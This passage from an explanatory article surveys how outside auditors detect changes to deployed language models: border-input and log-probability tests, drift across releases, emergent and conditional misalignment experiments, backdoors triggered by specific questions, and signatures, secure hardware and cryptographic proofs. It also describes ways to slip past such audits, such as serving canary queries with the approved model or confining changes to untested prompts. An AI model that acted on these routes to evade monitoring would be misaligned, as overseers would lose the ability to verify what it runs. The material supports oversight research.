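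Adapters were hard to detect with every method. In the smallest model, one step of adapter training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it took 256 adapter steps to move them as far as a single ordinary step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that an adapter can change the weights only in a limited set of directions, so it can reproduce only part of a full update. The experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty because it used the same learning rate for both kinds of training, whereas developers commonly train adapters at a much higher rate. A commercial adapter could therefore be easier to detect than these, though an operator could also train one in a way that keeps the weight changes small.

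### Prompts on the border between two answers

Most endpoints return only text, and equality testing is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how to get more information from each answer by using border inputs, which are prompts where two candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores. On these prompts, even a slight change to the weights can change which one the model outputs.

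The effect depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The software divides each token's score by the temperature τ before turning the scores into probabilities. At τ = 1 a slightly better score makes a token slightly more likely, while near zero the best token wins almost every time. For a small change to the weights in a direction h, the strength of the signal in one answer is

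SNR² = (1/τ²) · hᵀ Jᵀ Σ J h

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The matrix J gives the rate at which each token's score responds to each weight, and Σ describes the spread of the output probabilities. With only two plausible tokens, the formula reduces to

SNR² = p(1 − p) d² / τ²

where p is the probability of one of them and d is the rate at which the change moves the gap between their scores. If the tokens are tied, p stays at one half, and lowering the temperature makes the signal grow without limit. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero much faster than τ² does, and the signal disappears. The paper describes this split as a phase transition.

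For the best possible test, the chance of missing a change of size ε after n answers approaches

Φ( z − ε √n · SNR )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 if the auditor accepts 5% false alarms. For the chance of a miss to be 5% as well, ε √n · SNR has to be about 3.3. The smallest change that the auditor can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3/(SNR · √n). Collecting four times as many answers or doubling the SNR would halve this minimum.

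Suppose two tokens are tied and an update moves their scores apart by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and the auditor needs roughly 430,000 answers to be confident of the difference. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%, and about 43 answers are enough. But if that token had already led by 0.1, the same update would raise its probability at the lower temperature only from 99.995% to 99.998%, and 43 answers would almost certainly all be the same both before and after.

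The researchers found many exact ties in practice, though these should almost never happen if scores can take any value. They attribute the ties to rounding and to the same fluctuations that affect log probabilities. Their method, B3IT, searches for ties by sending up to several thousand one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeping those that don't always produce the same first token. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. To check for a change, it collects three new answers per prompt and compares their frequencies with those recorded earlier.

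Three answers per prompt is a small sample, but a change to the model usually breaks the tie between two tokens so thoroughly that the same one appears every time. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with an even tie still gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. All five prompts do so only about once in a thousand checks, which is why the method averages over them.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same price. For a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87, so an unaltered model would still score higher than the altered one in about one comparison in eight. An auditor can avoid some of these errors by repeating the check on later days, since a lasting change will still be there.

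### The floor is not a fixed number

Nagaraj's theorem treats the threshold δ as fixed, but the results for border inputs show that a model has no single detection threshold. For an auditor who counts answers, the threshold falls as the number of answers rises. It also depends on the prompts, because SNR² is the Fisher information in one answer, which determines how far the weights can move before a test detects the change. Replacing an ordinary canary with a border input can shrink the undetectable region more than thousands of extra answers would.

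The theorem's proof requires the output probabilities to vary continuously with the weights, which fails at a temperature of exactly zero. If an ideal machine chose at random between two exactly tied tokens, an arbitrarily small change to the weights could break the tie and make one token's probability jump from one half to one. Chauvin and colleagues show that changes in almost every direction would have this effect.

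On real machines, there is again a limit to how small a change a test can readily detect. The fluctuations that let both tokens appear at temperature zero also make the switch from one to the other gradual, so a shift much smaller than the fluctuations changes the tokens' frequencies only slightly. An auditor could still detect it by collecting enough answers, as long as nothing else changes in the meantime. But providers replace chips and update software, which can also alter the outputs. Once a test is sensitive enough to pick up these effects, collecting more answers mostly produces more alarms caused by maintenance. In practice, the smallest weight change an outside auditor can detect therefore depends on how steady the rest of the service is, which the auditor neither controls nor observes.

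### Changes in live services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They compared each endpoint's answers with those from Meta's published weights and found that 11 endpoints differed. Perplexity's version of one model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did.

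All of Together AI's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. Either these models weren't quantized or the test missed the quantization, as it nearly always did with 8-bit weights in the character experiments. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, and says that he did the work at Stanford and that no provider saw the results before publication.

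Log-probability tracking made it cheap to monitor models for changes. The 2025 study sampled 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months, though it followed each endpoint for only about twelve weeks on average. It found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where a customer might expect the published weights to stay the same.

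The monitoring that produced these counts was less sensitive than the benchmark tests. An auditor who tested one endpoint every hour with a 5% false alarm rate would get about 438 false alarms a year. The researchers therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which must have excluded many small changes. They also compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 just before it. This detects sudden jumps, but a model that changed slightly every day might never set off an alarm. To detect gradual adaptation, an auditor would have to compare current readings with those from the day of approval.

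For the 2026 paper, researchers searched 131 of the cheaper endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. The live monitoring used an earlier set of candidates, 53 of which had border inputs. The researchers collected three answers per prompt each day for 23 days. During that time, eight endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days.

One of the eight changes has a documented cause. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-weight one. It had announced this in its changelog, but as Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, software written for the old model would have switched to the new one without any action by its owner. For most of the other changes in the two studies, nobody outside the companies knows whether they were real or what caused them.

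### Failures at Anthropic and xAI

In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models' answers worse. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks, according to the border-input paper.

A cheap outside monitor might not have done better. If 16% of requests go wrong, the frequency of any answer can shift by at most 16 percentage points. Chauvin and colleagues' rule for live monitoring requires a shift of 50 points that lasts four days, so it would probably have missed the fault. An auditor could detect a 16-point shift by collecting more answers, but would have to decide in advance that partial faults were worth the expense.

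The other case concerns Grok, xAI's model on the social network X. Three times in 2025, users of X received a version with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A new system prompt can shift the probability of even the first token, so tracking log probabilities could in principle detect the change. But the monitoring studies tested APIs for developers, and a monitor on the API would miss a change made only to the prompt on X. Auditors therefore have to test each product through which the public uses a model, including chat products that offer no log probabilities and no control over the temperature.

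### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods shows what caused an alarm, which could be new weights, a different system prompt, quantization or new chips. In one case from the 2025 study, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens. The researchers asked several providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

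*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) reports the same difficulty after four small experiments on deployed systems. The experiments examined safety responses that redirect the user without refusing, differences between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one service, and repeated questions over 30 days. Behaviour could vary in all four respects. The researchers couldn't attribute the variation to a particular cause because no provider publicly ties its live system to a specific evaluated model.

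An alarm is even less informative for a product that learns from its users. Cursor's Tab model changes every couple of hours by design, so a sensitive test would detect a change almost every time. The auditor would need to match each alarm to a declared update. An undeclared change made alongside a declared one would not produce a separate alarm.

Nor does an alarm show whether the change matters. A harmless change of hardware may produce a clear signal, while a change in how the model handles one dangerous request may produce a faint one. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, instead test a behaviour that the auditor has chosen, such as toxic language, and let the auditor set a tolerance ε for acceptable movement. A scoring program rates the approved model's answer to each prompt, b, and the live model's answer, b′. The test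 works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of play money, and after each prompt multiplies it by

( 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) ) / e^ε

The function φ is a small neural network, trained on earlier prompts to find scores more typical of the approved model. If the behaviour has stayed within the tolerance, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt without the risk of a false alarm building up. The hourly tests could avoid that buildup only by using a very high threshold.

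With ε at zero, Richter and colleagues tried the method on three open models from which they had removed the safety training. On one, a Llama model, the method detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 prompts. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of trials on unaltered models. The result applies only to the behaviour the auditor chose to score, so a model could pass a toxicity test after becoming more willing to help with a cyberattack.

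## Can a change too small to detect still do harm?

Nagaraj's theorem shows that every output test misses all sufficiently small changes to a model's weights. This matters to the public only if such a change can hurt someone, which the theorem does not settle. There is a good argument that it can't, based on the same property of language models that the proof depends on.

### Why a small enough change is harmless

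A language model's output probabilities vary continuously with its weights. So for any prompt, a small enough change to the weights shifts no next-token probability by more than a chosen tolerance, say a tenth of a percentage point. How small the change must be depends on the prompt. But the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous, because the model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length, written in a fixed vocabulary of tokens. A change small enough for the most sensitive prompt is therefore small enough for all of them, and shifts no token's probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point on any prompt.

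On the canaries, the auditor can calculate the largest possible shift. If the divergence between the approved and current outputs is D, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any answer has moved by at most √(D/2). That limit is 2.2 percentage points at a threshold of 0.001 nats, and 0.07 points at 0.000001 nats, the threshold that Nagaraj derived from simulated noise.

The argument proves that some undetectable changes are harmless, but not that all are. The auditor measures outputs only on the canaries, and a much larger change to the model may barely affect those outputs.

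### Prompts nobody tested

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))). The auditor has one canary, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If w₂ rises from 0 to 5, the canary's output doesn't change, because w₂ is multiplied by 0. But for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the probability of yes rises from 50% to 99.3%.

In a larger model, we can count the independent directions in which small weight changes leave the canaries' output probabilities approximately unchanged. A canary with K possible outputs has K − 1 independent probabilities, because they must add up to one. Keeping these probabilities fixed for m canaries therefore imposes at most m(K − 1) conditions on a change to the weights. For small changes, each condition is approximately a linear equation. With d weights, at least d − m(K − 1) independent directions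 satisfy all of these equations.

In Nagaraj's simulated classifier, keeping the test outputs exactly the same imposes 160 conditions on 24 weights, and only changes in the eight harmless directions meet them all. Any change in his simulations that does damage elsewhere therefore also alters the test outputs, even if only slightly.

Suppose a language model has a billion weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and an auditor reads the full first-token probabilities for 1,000 prompts. Those probabilities impose about 100 million conditions on the weights. To first order, this leaves at least 900 million free directions, in which the weights can move without changing the probabilities. An auditor who receives only the 20 most likely tokens for each prompt has at most about 20,000 conditions. A long enough move in a free direction may still affect the tested prompts, and many free directions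 may do nothing on any prompt. But there is a great deal of room for changes that affect only untested prompts.

An ordinary update is unlikely to leave the tested outputs unchanged. Although B3IT's five border inputs impose only about five conditions on billions of weights, it did well at detecting a single step of fine-tuning, because training that isn't designed to preserve particular outputs nearly always changes them a little. And an operator who doesn't know the border inputs can't design an update to preserve the model's outputs on them.

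An operator could still confine a change to rare prompts, deliberately or by accident. If the change affects 1 in 100 of the prompts that people send, 1,000 canary prompts drawn at random from the same mix will almost certainly include an affected one. If it affects 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that they include none. Using a fresh set every month for a year lowers the chance of missing the change to 30%, but the auditor must have recorded the approved model's answers to all 12,000 prompts beforehand.

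In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a narrow effect of this sort in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on recipes, 80% for harmless dishes without fish and 20% for fish dishes with a deliberately poisonous ingredient. They then asked it eight general questions, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers, meaning answers at odds with human values. Misaligned answers appeared when they gave the questions a maritime theme. The model gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Fine-tuning did not change the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

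An auditor who looked for harmful answers without mentioning the sea would have passed this model, though comparing token probabilities might well have shown that somebody had fine-tuned it.

### Cut-offs and long tasks

A slight shift in a probability can reverse a decision. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank rejects everyone above 0.5. If 100,000 applicants have evenly spread scores, raising every score by 0.001 turns about 100 approvals into rejections. The number would be higher if many applicants had scores just below the cut-off.

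Language models also have a cut-off at temperature zero, where they always pick the highest-scoring token, so a tiny change to the weights can swap two nearly tied tokens. If these are "yes" and "no" at the start of an answer, the rest of the answer will follow from the new first word. The border inputs that the auditor has found may not include the prompts that produce these near-ties.

Long tasks magnify small shifts in a different way. Imagine an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions to complete a task, each with a 0.01% chance of deleting something important. The chance of at least one such mistake during the task is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. If an update raises the chance per action to 0.1%, the figure for the whole task becomes 63%. Yet the divergence for a single action is

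0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 0.00067 nats

This divergence is below the threshold of 0.001 that Nagaraj used in study B5. The formula weights each outcome by its probability under the approved model, so it gives little weight to anything that model almost never did. This is a weakness in a safety test, because harmful actions should be among the rarest. The divergence in the other direction, from the live model to the approved one, is 0.0014 nats, which is above the threshold. The log probability of the harmful action rises by 2.3, which is an obvious jump, but an API that returns only the top few tokens may not report it.

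This magnification has a limit. If no event's probability moves by more than ε at any single step, whatever happened earlier in the task, then the probability of any outcome of n steps can move by at most nε. Continuity therefore still protects the user, but to get the same assurance about a task of 1,000 actions, an auditor needs a tolerance 1,000 times tighter for each action. Alternatively, the auditor can test whole tasks. The divergences of independent actions add up, so the agent's 1,000 actions have a total divergence of 0.67 nats.

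A small change can also harm many people when a product is widely used. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so one more harmful answer of some kind per million requests would mean 400 more every day. No canary set of ordinary size could measure that increase by counting answers.

### Drift over many releases

A model that learns in use changes many times, and the audit result depends on which version the auditor compares it with. Nagaraj's canary test always uses the approved version, but in one form of his telemetry rule, the current model becomes the new reference after each packet. An auditor might want to do the same with the canaries, recording new outputs whenever a release passes, because legitimate learning would otherwise eventually set off the alarm and keep it on.

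In the earlier one-weight example, the approved model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and the threshold is 0.001 nats. Suppose each release lowers the weight by 0.08.

| Release | Chance of yes | Divergence from previous release (nats) | Divergence from approved version (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| 12 | 78% | 0.0005 | 0.053 |
| 27 | 51% | 0.0008 | 0.35 |
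| 55 | 10% | 0.0003 | 1.76 |

An auditor who resets the baseline after every release never gets an alarm, even though the model ends up outputting "no" as often as it once output "yes". At Composer's pace of one release every five hours, this change would take less than twelve days. An auditor who keeps the original baseline gets an alarm at the second release.

Adding up the divergences between successive releases doesn't solve the problem, because the sum understates the total change. Here the sum is only 0.032 nats, about 1/55 of the true divergence between the first and last releases. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so for ten equal steps in the same direction, the sum is ten times the divergence of one step, but the divergence from start to finish is about a hundred times that of one step.

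The auditor can allow some learning and still limit drift by comparing each release with both the previous release and the approved version. In this example, a tight limit of 0.001 nats between releases and a looser limit of 0.05 nats from the approved version would trigger an alarm at release 12, when the chance of yes has fallen to 78%. However, the fixed baseline limits total drift only on the canaries. On other prompts, slow drift is as unrestricted as a single large change.

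### Small changes with broad effects

Experiments confirm that the size of a change to the weights does not reliably predict its effect. In study A1, Nagaraj compared equal-sized changes to his classifier along the gradient of its error and at right angles to it, at four sizes between 0.1 and 1. The change along the gradient produced 2.28 to 2.39 times as much divergence as the change at right angles, averaging 2.33. He cautions that the ratio depends on the starting weights, the inputs and the directions chosen. The difference is also modest, and none of these changes was hard to detect, since even the smallest divergence, 0.0085 nats, was more than eight times the threshold in B5.

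The gap was much wider in *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), a study of a small language model that got stuck in loops while reasoning. When the researchers used gradients to choose which weights to edit, changing 140 weights achieved most of the improvement. When they chose weights at random, changing 1,398 wasn't enough, and they had to change 139,750 to match the gradient-chosen edits. A gradient-chosen edit of 1,398 weights needed only fifty training examples and about two minutes of training. These edits repaired the model, but they suggest how small a harmful edit might be.

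A large change to a model's weights is still a reason for concern, even though a small one isn't proof of safety. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers alter a model's weights to change a fact it has learned. Larger updates tended to damage the model's general performance, and methods that restricted the size of the update did less damage.

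Fine-tuning on narrow data can also have broad effects on a model's behavior. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers, such as praising Nazi ideology or recommending crimes, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

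Training data can have such an effect without containing anything visibly harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same insecure-code training and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences, which would have looked harmless to an auditor, could still make it misaligned.

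In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that a very small adapter can also produce broad misbehaviour. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's weight matrices, and its rank is the number of columns in the first. A rank-one adapter for a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix contains 10,000 numbers, while the matrix contains 25 million. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), training a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice. With a single rank-one adapter, the model's rate of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions rose sharply.

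Rao and colleagues also found the effect less stable than earlier work had suggested. Forty examples of good advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. A low-rank change can also move the weights a lot. Their rank-one adapter used a scaling factor of 256, which greatly enlarges its effect. The experiment shows that a change with few adjustable numbers can have broad consequences, but it doesn't show this for a change that is small in size.

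In one larger model, the lowest rank even had the broadest effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports on adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 trained on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The share of the model's coherent prose answers that were misaligned fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Two smaller models showed no such pattern, with rates of about 2% or less at every rank, so it may be peculiar to the larger model.

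### Would a test have caught them?

Testing only with openly harmful requests would have missed several of these changes, because the damage appeared in the models' answers to innocent questions. Rao and colleagues ran StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, on their models and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Betley and colleagues likewise found that their models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

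Even the usual eight innocent questions can fail to reveal it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items. They expressed each increase as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A shift of 0.31 raises a rate of 50% to about 65%. Averaged over the models, the versions trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but shifted by 0.18 in discrimination. Those trained on misaligned maths answers also scored zero but shifted by 0.31 in deception.

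The two newest models in the comparison changed least on average. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001 on average, possibly because the adapters reached only part of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B shifted by 0.079 on average but by 0.425 in deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Under ordinary questioning, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%. In a separate test that began with training on insecure code alone, further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation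 also didn't fully remove the problem.

An auditor who tests for any change in a model doesn't have to guess the right question to ask. Betley and colleagues checked an open model every ten steps as they trained some copies on insecure code and others on secure code. The log probabilities of the answers shifted quickly from the start in both groups, and the groups began to differ only after about 40 steps. An auditor tracking log probabilities would probably have noticed the training before the misbehaviour became distinct, but would also have flagged the harmless copies.

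In the TinyChange benchmark, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning was often detectable, which suggests that most of these changes would also have been easy to notice. This is less certain for the rank-one adapters, because adapters were the hardest changes to detect in that benchmark and nobody seems to have run a sensitive change detector on these ones. None of the experiments demonstrates a harmful change that such a detector would miss.

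An alarm is enough reason to demand an explanation from the operator if the model is supposed to stay fixed. But alarms are routine when a model retrains every few hours, so the auditor has to rely on questions about behaviour, and several of these fine-tuned models passed them.

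## Can a trusted fingerprint of the weights replace inspection?

A fingerprint tied securely to a service's answers would reveal any change to the weights, however small, but it would not show what the change does. Even auditors with very sensitive output tests have a reason to want such a fingerprint, because the provider runs the service and can use one model to answer the auditor and another to answer everybody else.

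### Changing the model after the audit

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculate how little an audit guarantees if the provider can replace the model afterwards. Their auditor measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The provider knows the measure and the auditor's questions. The replacement model must give the same answers to those questions, in case the auditor repeats them, but it can answer all others differently.

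Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 possible applicants, 300 in one group and 700 in the other. The auditor tests 10% of each group, and the model approves half of those tested in both. A replacement could keep these answers, approve everyone else in the first group and reject everyone else in the second. The approval rates would then be 95% and 5%, a gap of 90 percentage points where the auditor had measured none. The gap could equally be 90 points in the other direction. For a model that can fit any set of answers, Godinot and colleagues prove that the distance between the two extremes is

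2 − (share of the first group tested + share of the second group tested)

This is 1.8 in the example, and the maximum is 2.

The formula doesn't depend on which applicants the auditor picks. If a model can fit anything, the auditor can't use its answer about one applicant to predict its answer about another, so choosing applicants carefully works no better than sampling the same number at random from each group. The auditor can narrow the range only by running more tests. The same applies if the auditor doesn't know what type of model the provider uses.

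No real model can fit every possible dataset, so Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can memorise many arbitrary answers and stay accurate elsewhere. For these models they prove only a minimum range, which doesn't establish that no strategy beats random sampling. They also tested 500 configurations of four standard model types on three tabular datasets, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. More flexible models left a wider range, close to the maximum on two of the datasets, while simple models left a narrow one on the larger datasets. The experiments didn't include language models, and they measured the worst a provider could do, which may be far from what any provider does.

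A secret canary set makes it harder for a provider to swap the model after an audit. But a provider that recognised the canary questions as they arrived could, even during the audit, answer the auditor with the approved model and its customers with another.

*Trust from afar*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests ways of exposing altered copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The choice of questions mattered more than the type of alteration. A service that switched between models passed a test made of repeated tokens but failed the first test that mixed different kinds of question. A copy with a backdoor (behaviour that only a particular trigger brings out) passed every ordinary test but failed a single question written with the trigger in mind. An outside auditor would have to guess that trigger. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical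 test on its own can rule out switching. This should hold for models of any size, since auditors have data only on the answers they received.

*From Models to Services* (2026) points out that a statistical test needs the original weights to establish which model a service runs. Customers of a closed model don't have those weights, so they can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. They would not notice if the service had differed from the evaluated model since the first day.

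### Fingerprints and signatures

The simplest remedy starts with the auditor recording a hash of the weights at approval. Hashing a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights takes about a minute at one gigabyte a second. But the hash only identifies a file, and a provider could keep the approved file on one machine while serving customers from another machine with different weights.

Nagaraj therefore wants every answer to carry a digital signature:

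signature = Sign( y ‖ h ‖ t )

Here y is the answer, h is the latest code in the chain of hashes, t is the time, and ‖ joins them into one message. Signing takes a small fraction of a millisecond, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an answer is signed as coming from one version but the canary answers fit another, the auditor has evidence of a false statement that the signer can't deny making.

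Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The check for a contradiction also uses the canaries, so it works only if the two versions differ by more than the detection threshold, as Nagaraj acknowledges. A signature under the operator's control makes a lie easier to punish, but a signature makes a small change easier to detect only if the operator can't access the key.

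### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that runs software in isolation from the machine's owner. It hashes the program and the weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key that the owner can't read. The signed hash is called an attestation. Intel and AMD sell processors with this feature.

In Nagaraj's design, training and serving take place inside the protected area, which holds the key for signing answers. At each update, the hardware signs hashes of the old weights, the change and the training data. If the operator ran a second, unreported model, it couldn't sign its answers from outside the protected area, and the hardware would record it if it ran inside.

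The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The first is that nobody can extract the hardware's key and that the hardware accurately reports what it has loaded. In 2025, security researchers showed that people with physical access to a server, as operators have to their own, could defeat several widely used kinds of secure hardware.

The second assumption is that every answer carries a signature and that recipients reject answers without one. Few users of a chat product would check signatures, so their software would have to. An auditor could also collect signed answers from ordinary customers. That would deal with switching models during an audit, because customers' answers would need to carry the same approved fingerprint as the auditor's.

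The last condition is that nobody alters an answer after it leaves the protected area. Nagaraj thinks this condition is the most likely to fail in practice. A provider may have good reason to process answers further, for example to filter out dangerous content, and every signature would still be valid. He therefore recommends continuing to run canary tests on the answers customers receive.

Attestation requires far less computing than a mathematical proof, because the hardware only identifies what it is running and doesn't have to prove each calculation. The main drawback is the restricted choice of equipment. Song notes that the method ties a provider to particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It also requires the auditor to trust the chip maker instead of the operator.

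### Mathematical proof

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust the operator or the chip maker. The provider proves that a given answer follows from a given prompt, a random seed it didn't choose, and the weights with the approved fingerprint. The auditor can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

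A well-known shortcut for checking a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, shows why the size of a change doesn't affect the chance of detecting it. Suppose the provider claims that A times B equals C. The auditor picks a column of random numbers, r, and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. If one entry of C is wrong by e, the two results differ by e times one of the random numbers, so they agree only if that number is zero. With two billion values to draw from, this happens on average once in two billion checks, whether e is one or a million.

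Practical systems combine many checks in a similar way. The provider first commits to the weights and all intermediate values through a tree of hashes. The random numbers then come from hashing these commitments, so the provider can't know them in time to choose values that would pass.

The checks need exact arithmetic, but language models normally use rounded decimals, whose results vary slightly from run to run. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore produces proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

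The fingerprint in such a proof is of the whole-number version of the model, so the auditor has to test and approve that version. Converting the model to whole numbers probably changes its behaviour more than many of the small updates an auditor is trying to catch.

Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, and describes such methods as impractical. The table compares three other systems. The figures for zkLLM, published in 2024, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic, come from Solberg.

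| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights (16 billion used per token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

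The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers the single most likely token to follow a given text, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of tokens and where the reply ends. But about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the current Sable system for models whose weights are already public.

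Proving an answer still takes much longer than producing it. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover and cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times the time a conventional eight-processor system needs to read in the same text.

But an auditor doesn't need a proof for every answer. If a provider used other weights for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer from those weights. At Sable's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had chosen, and it would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone. With 32 users at once, that version generated text 79% as fast as a common 8-bit version of the same model.

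### Cheaper checks and what they miss

Several methods need less computation because they check only part of the model's work or allow small differences. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the server commits to all its intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the model and the weights that connect them. On the same Llama model as zkLLM, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the auditor's check took 12.4 milliseconds. But the check would miss an altered weight that doesn't affect the revealed values.

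Song's system leaves the provider's normal service unchanged and later proves a random sample of the calculations. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

By default, Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools and sets σ at one half. A provider that did half the work wrongly would then have almost no chance of escaping detection, even after an enormous number of attempts, but this guarantee doesn't cover a provider that did slightly less than half of it wrongly. If an update affected one calculation in 10,000, a pool's 105 samples would include an affected one only about 1% of the time.

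The system also has to accept ordinary rounding differences, so a change that affects each calculation by less than those differences would always pass. Song designed it to catch providers who save money by running cheaper models, which usually causes much larger changes. Even so, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of processor time.

*TOPLOC*, a 2025 paper, offers a less resource-intensive option for auditors who have a copy of the weights. The provider stores a 258-byte summary of the model's intermediate values for every 32 tokens, and the auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the summary. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. But it tolerates small differences between machines, so some changes must be too small for it to detect.

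These savings therefore bring back a detection floor. In Song's system, the floor depends partly on how much of the computation a change affects, and in *TOPLOC* on how far the change moves the intermediate values. Neither a hash signed by sound hardware nor an exact proof of the full computation has such a floor, though the proof has a negligible chance of error.

### Prompts, memory and later processing

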